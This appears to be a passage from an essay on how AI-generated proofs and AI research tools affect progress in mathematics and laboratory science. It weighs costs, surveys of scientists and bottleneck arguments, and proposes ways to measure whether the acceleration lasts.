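OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on about 9% of them. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The higher figure is about a month of a professor's pay, though these figures leave out the cost of training the model. Any such estimate depends on knowing the number of failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, it did not say how many other problems it had tried, as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out.

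Cheaper calculation had done much less for proofs. Between 1992 and 2025 the price of a calculation fell about 800,000-fold at Epoch AI's recent rate for AI chips, or about 60 million-fold at Nordhaus's long-run rate, but mathematicians still resolved fewer than one of the top 100 problems a year. Computers did help with some famous proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. But they first had to find an argument that reduced infinitely many possible maps to those cases, which a faster computer could not have found.

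Most of AI's results were general proofs, a kind of work that people had still done themselves through fifty years of faster computers. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI was doing the same work as earlier computers on a larger scale, by searching through examples until one refuted a conjecture. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up almost the same share of OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372.

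That jump is good evidence against treating reasoning as just more cheap calculation, but it doesn't show that σ is high. In Benjamin Jones's formula, progress on a fixed budget can rise 68-fold if machines take over at least 88% of the work, measured by its old cost, with σ at 0.5, or at least 95% with σ at 0.3. The budget was not really fixed, because AI companies put new effort into problems that few people were working on. Still, someone who believes the tasks are strong complements can accept the whole jump and conclude that machines now do nearly all of the work in proving a theorem.

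### Proofs that few people understand

Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and the October results in theoretical computer science show what may become scarce next. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly at large sizes, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that, for many of these problems, finding an even slightly better approximation than the standard one is also too hard. OpenAI's model also proved L = BPL, which means that if a computer can solve a problem with very little memory by making random choices, it can also do so without them.

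The computer program Lean has checked the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture line by line, but people had much more trouble with it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it introduces a completely new and bizarre code. The day after the release, almost nobody had understood any of the 372 results.

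In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) treat this as the main problem. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. That process depends on human attention, which is in fixed supply. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that if AI produces hundreds of dense manuscripts at once, mathematicians will not be able to separate the valuable ones from the noise.

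In this argument the bottleneck is attention, much as it is in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scientific papers. The argument is more convincing about what mathematicians learn than about whether the theorems are true, because 42% of the October results come with complete Lean certificates. For those, a person needs to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem, and for one major result on the prime numbers that statement is nine lines long. The results without certificates take more work to check. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

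AI can also do some of the reading. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model, Astra, what one part of the proof established, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. Four other papers in the release already build on the result about primes. So mathematical progress might continue without much human understanding, at least for a while.

Uses outside mathematics may take longer. Aaronson knew of no direct practical application for any of the results. One of them breaks a barrier from the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly, but the theoretical gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use the new method soon. He is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers would find practical uses for some of them. In his view, people need to understand a proof before they can benefit from it, unless they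 leave the understanding to AI as well.

The number of solved problems also overstates how much of mathematics AI has taken over. Calegari (2026) calls the release a watershed in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, but notes that it made "barely a dent" on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures in number theory. He argues that even solving all of those would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. Someone still has to find the field's next questions and concepts.

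### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Outside mathematics, the best evidence on bottlenecks is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

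A scientist who works 45 hours a week and puts all seven saved hours back into research gets about 18% more done, which is useful but not transformative. If people account for two-thirds of research costs, this gives 11% or 12% more progress under Benjamin Jones's formula, whether σ is 0.5 or 1. Checking AI's output may reduce the gain further. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall's article for Scientific American, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on such checks.

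In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as collecting data or running experiments. This is what should happen when tasks are complementary, because untested hypotheses accumulate if AI makes it easier to come up with them but no easier to test them.

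AI can still help scientists even when their backlogs are growing. A laboratory with time to test ten ideas can choose better from 50 than from 12, provided somebody can tell which are promising. Backlogs may also have been growing before AI, and the study has no earlier survey for comparison. The researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Records of how scientists use AI mostly support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, examined about 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the main figures. Data analysis made up 34% of the work on Claude and 48% on its coding version, and writing made up 32% on Claude. Scientists hardly used either version for the fifth of tasks that AI was least able to do,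 which include most physical work.

However, the researchers in Anthropic's survey used Claude relatively little for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they considered most important. Critics of the bottleneck view expect better reasoning to help laboratories choose better experiments. If scientists mostly use AI to analyse data and write papers, a modest gain so far is weak evidence against that expectation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a slightly different pattern in OpenAI's data. In *Science at the Frontier*, they studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of use, but scientists exploring a new direction often asked AI what to investigate.

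Anthropic's report also estimates that AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science with its current abilities, and raise it up to 15- or 16-fold if it took over every step that isn't physical. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). These are scenarios from an economic model that already assumes bottlenecks, so they cannot test whether the bottlenecks are real. They do show how large a gain someone who believes in bottlenecks now expects in fields that need few experiments.

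Scientists are more optimistic. Nearly 98% of respondents to OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. It measures expectations, and most scientists have not yet had time to see whether AI shortens a ten-year project.

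### Proteins from design to test

Cheap reasoning could help a laboratory design proteins, but it couldn't replace testing them. Hall notes that a laboratory has to build a predicted protein and test it in a living system, whereas a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules.

Suppose an AI model designs proteins to bind to a chosen target molecule, which is often an early step towards a drug. If each design independently has a 10% chance of binding, the laboratory needs to test 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. If better reasoning raised the hit rate to 20%, the laboratory would need to test 14. Better reasoning would replace about half of the tests, so reasoning and testing are not strict complements. But a laboratory that tests all its candidates at the same time would wait about as long for 14 results as for 29, so it would save money and materials but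 little time.

Most of the time in drug development is spent later, testing whether a protein is safe and useful in animals and then in people. If a drug takes ten years to develop and design accounts for one of them, instant design would shorten the project to nine years. A larger gain would come from choosing candidates that are less likely to fail. If better reasoning raised the share of candidates that survive the trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, although each trial would take as long as before. A high binding rate in early tests would not guarantee a high success rate in the trials.

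Robots could shorten the physical work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can be very expensive. Models that simulate complicated experiments need data that is hard to get, so replacing an experiment with a calculation often requires more experiments first.

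So far, the results in laboratory fields fit the bottleneck view better than the view that reasoning was the only scarce input. They also fit it better than the harder-problems view, because scientists describe work waiting for tests rather than a shortage of good ideas. But this evidence comes from a period when AI could reason about experiments and rarely run them, and we can't tell from it how long that period will last.

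### Telling a jump from a lasting acceleration

A count of solved problems doesn't show whether mathematics will keep progressing faster. Over a century or more, mathematicians built up a stock of open problems they couldn't solve. A new ability could solve every problem within its reach in a year and then leave progress not much faster than before. The mathematician Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding some extremely distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing. He compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean.

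The top-100 list will therefore become a misleading measure of AI's ability. The recent record implies that each open problem on it has a 32% chance of being resolved within six months. If that chance stayed the same, AI would resolve about 22 more problems in the next six months, 15 in the following six, and ten in the six after that. The six-month count would have dropped by two-thirds from its recent level, even though AI was no less capable than before. A sharper drop would suggest that AI had already solved the easier problems, while a steady count would mean that it was improving fast enough to make up for the shrinking list.

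The problems on such lists may also be a poor sample of research. They have precise statements, a proof settles them, and they can't include questions that nobody has thought to ask yet. As late as August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The later results are much broader, and this doesn't depend on ranking problems by fame. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by how important language models judge them to be, and the October release had results on 90 of its 500.

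A better test would give each new model the problems that earlier ones failed to solve, including the more than 3,600 left over from OpenAI's attempt. If successive models kept solving a similar share at a similar or lower cost, the acceleration would be continuing. Mathematicians could also track problems that people or AI first pose after 2026. They would need to record how long each problem stays open and how often other work uses the answer, because quick answers to many uninteresting questions would also raise a simple count of solved problems.

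In laboratory science, the most useful measure would be the time from proposing a hypothesis to getting a tested result, tracked in the same laboratories for several years. Hours saved are a poor substitute, because a scientist can save seven hours a week and still wait just as long for the experiment. Researchers should also record how many tests each confirmed finding takes. If backlogs keep growing while that number falls, AI is helping scientists choose better experiments, but if the number stays the same, AI is mostly adding to the backlog.
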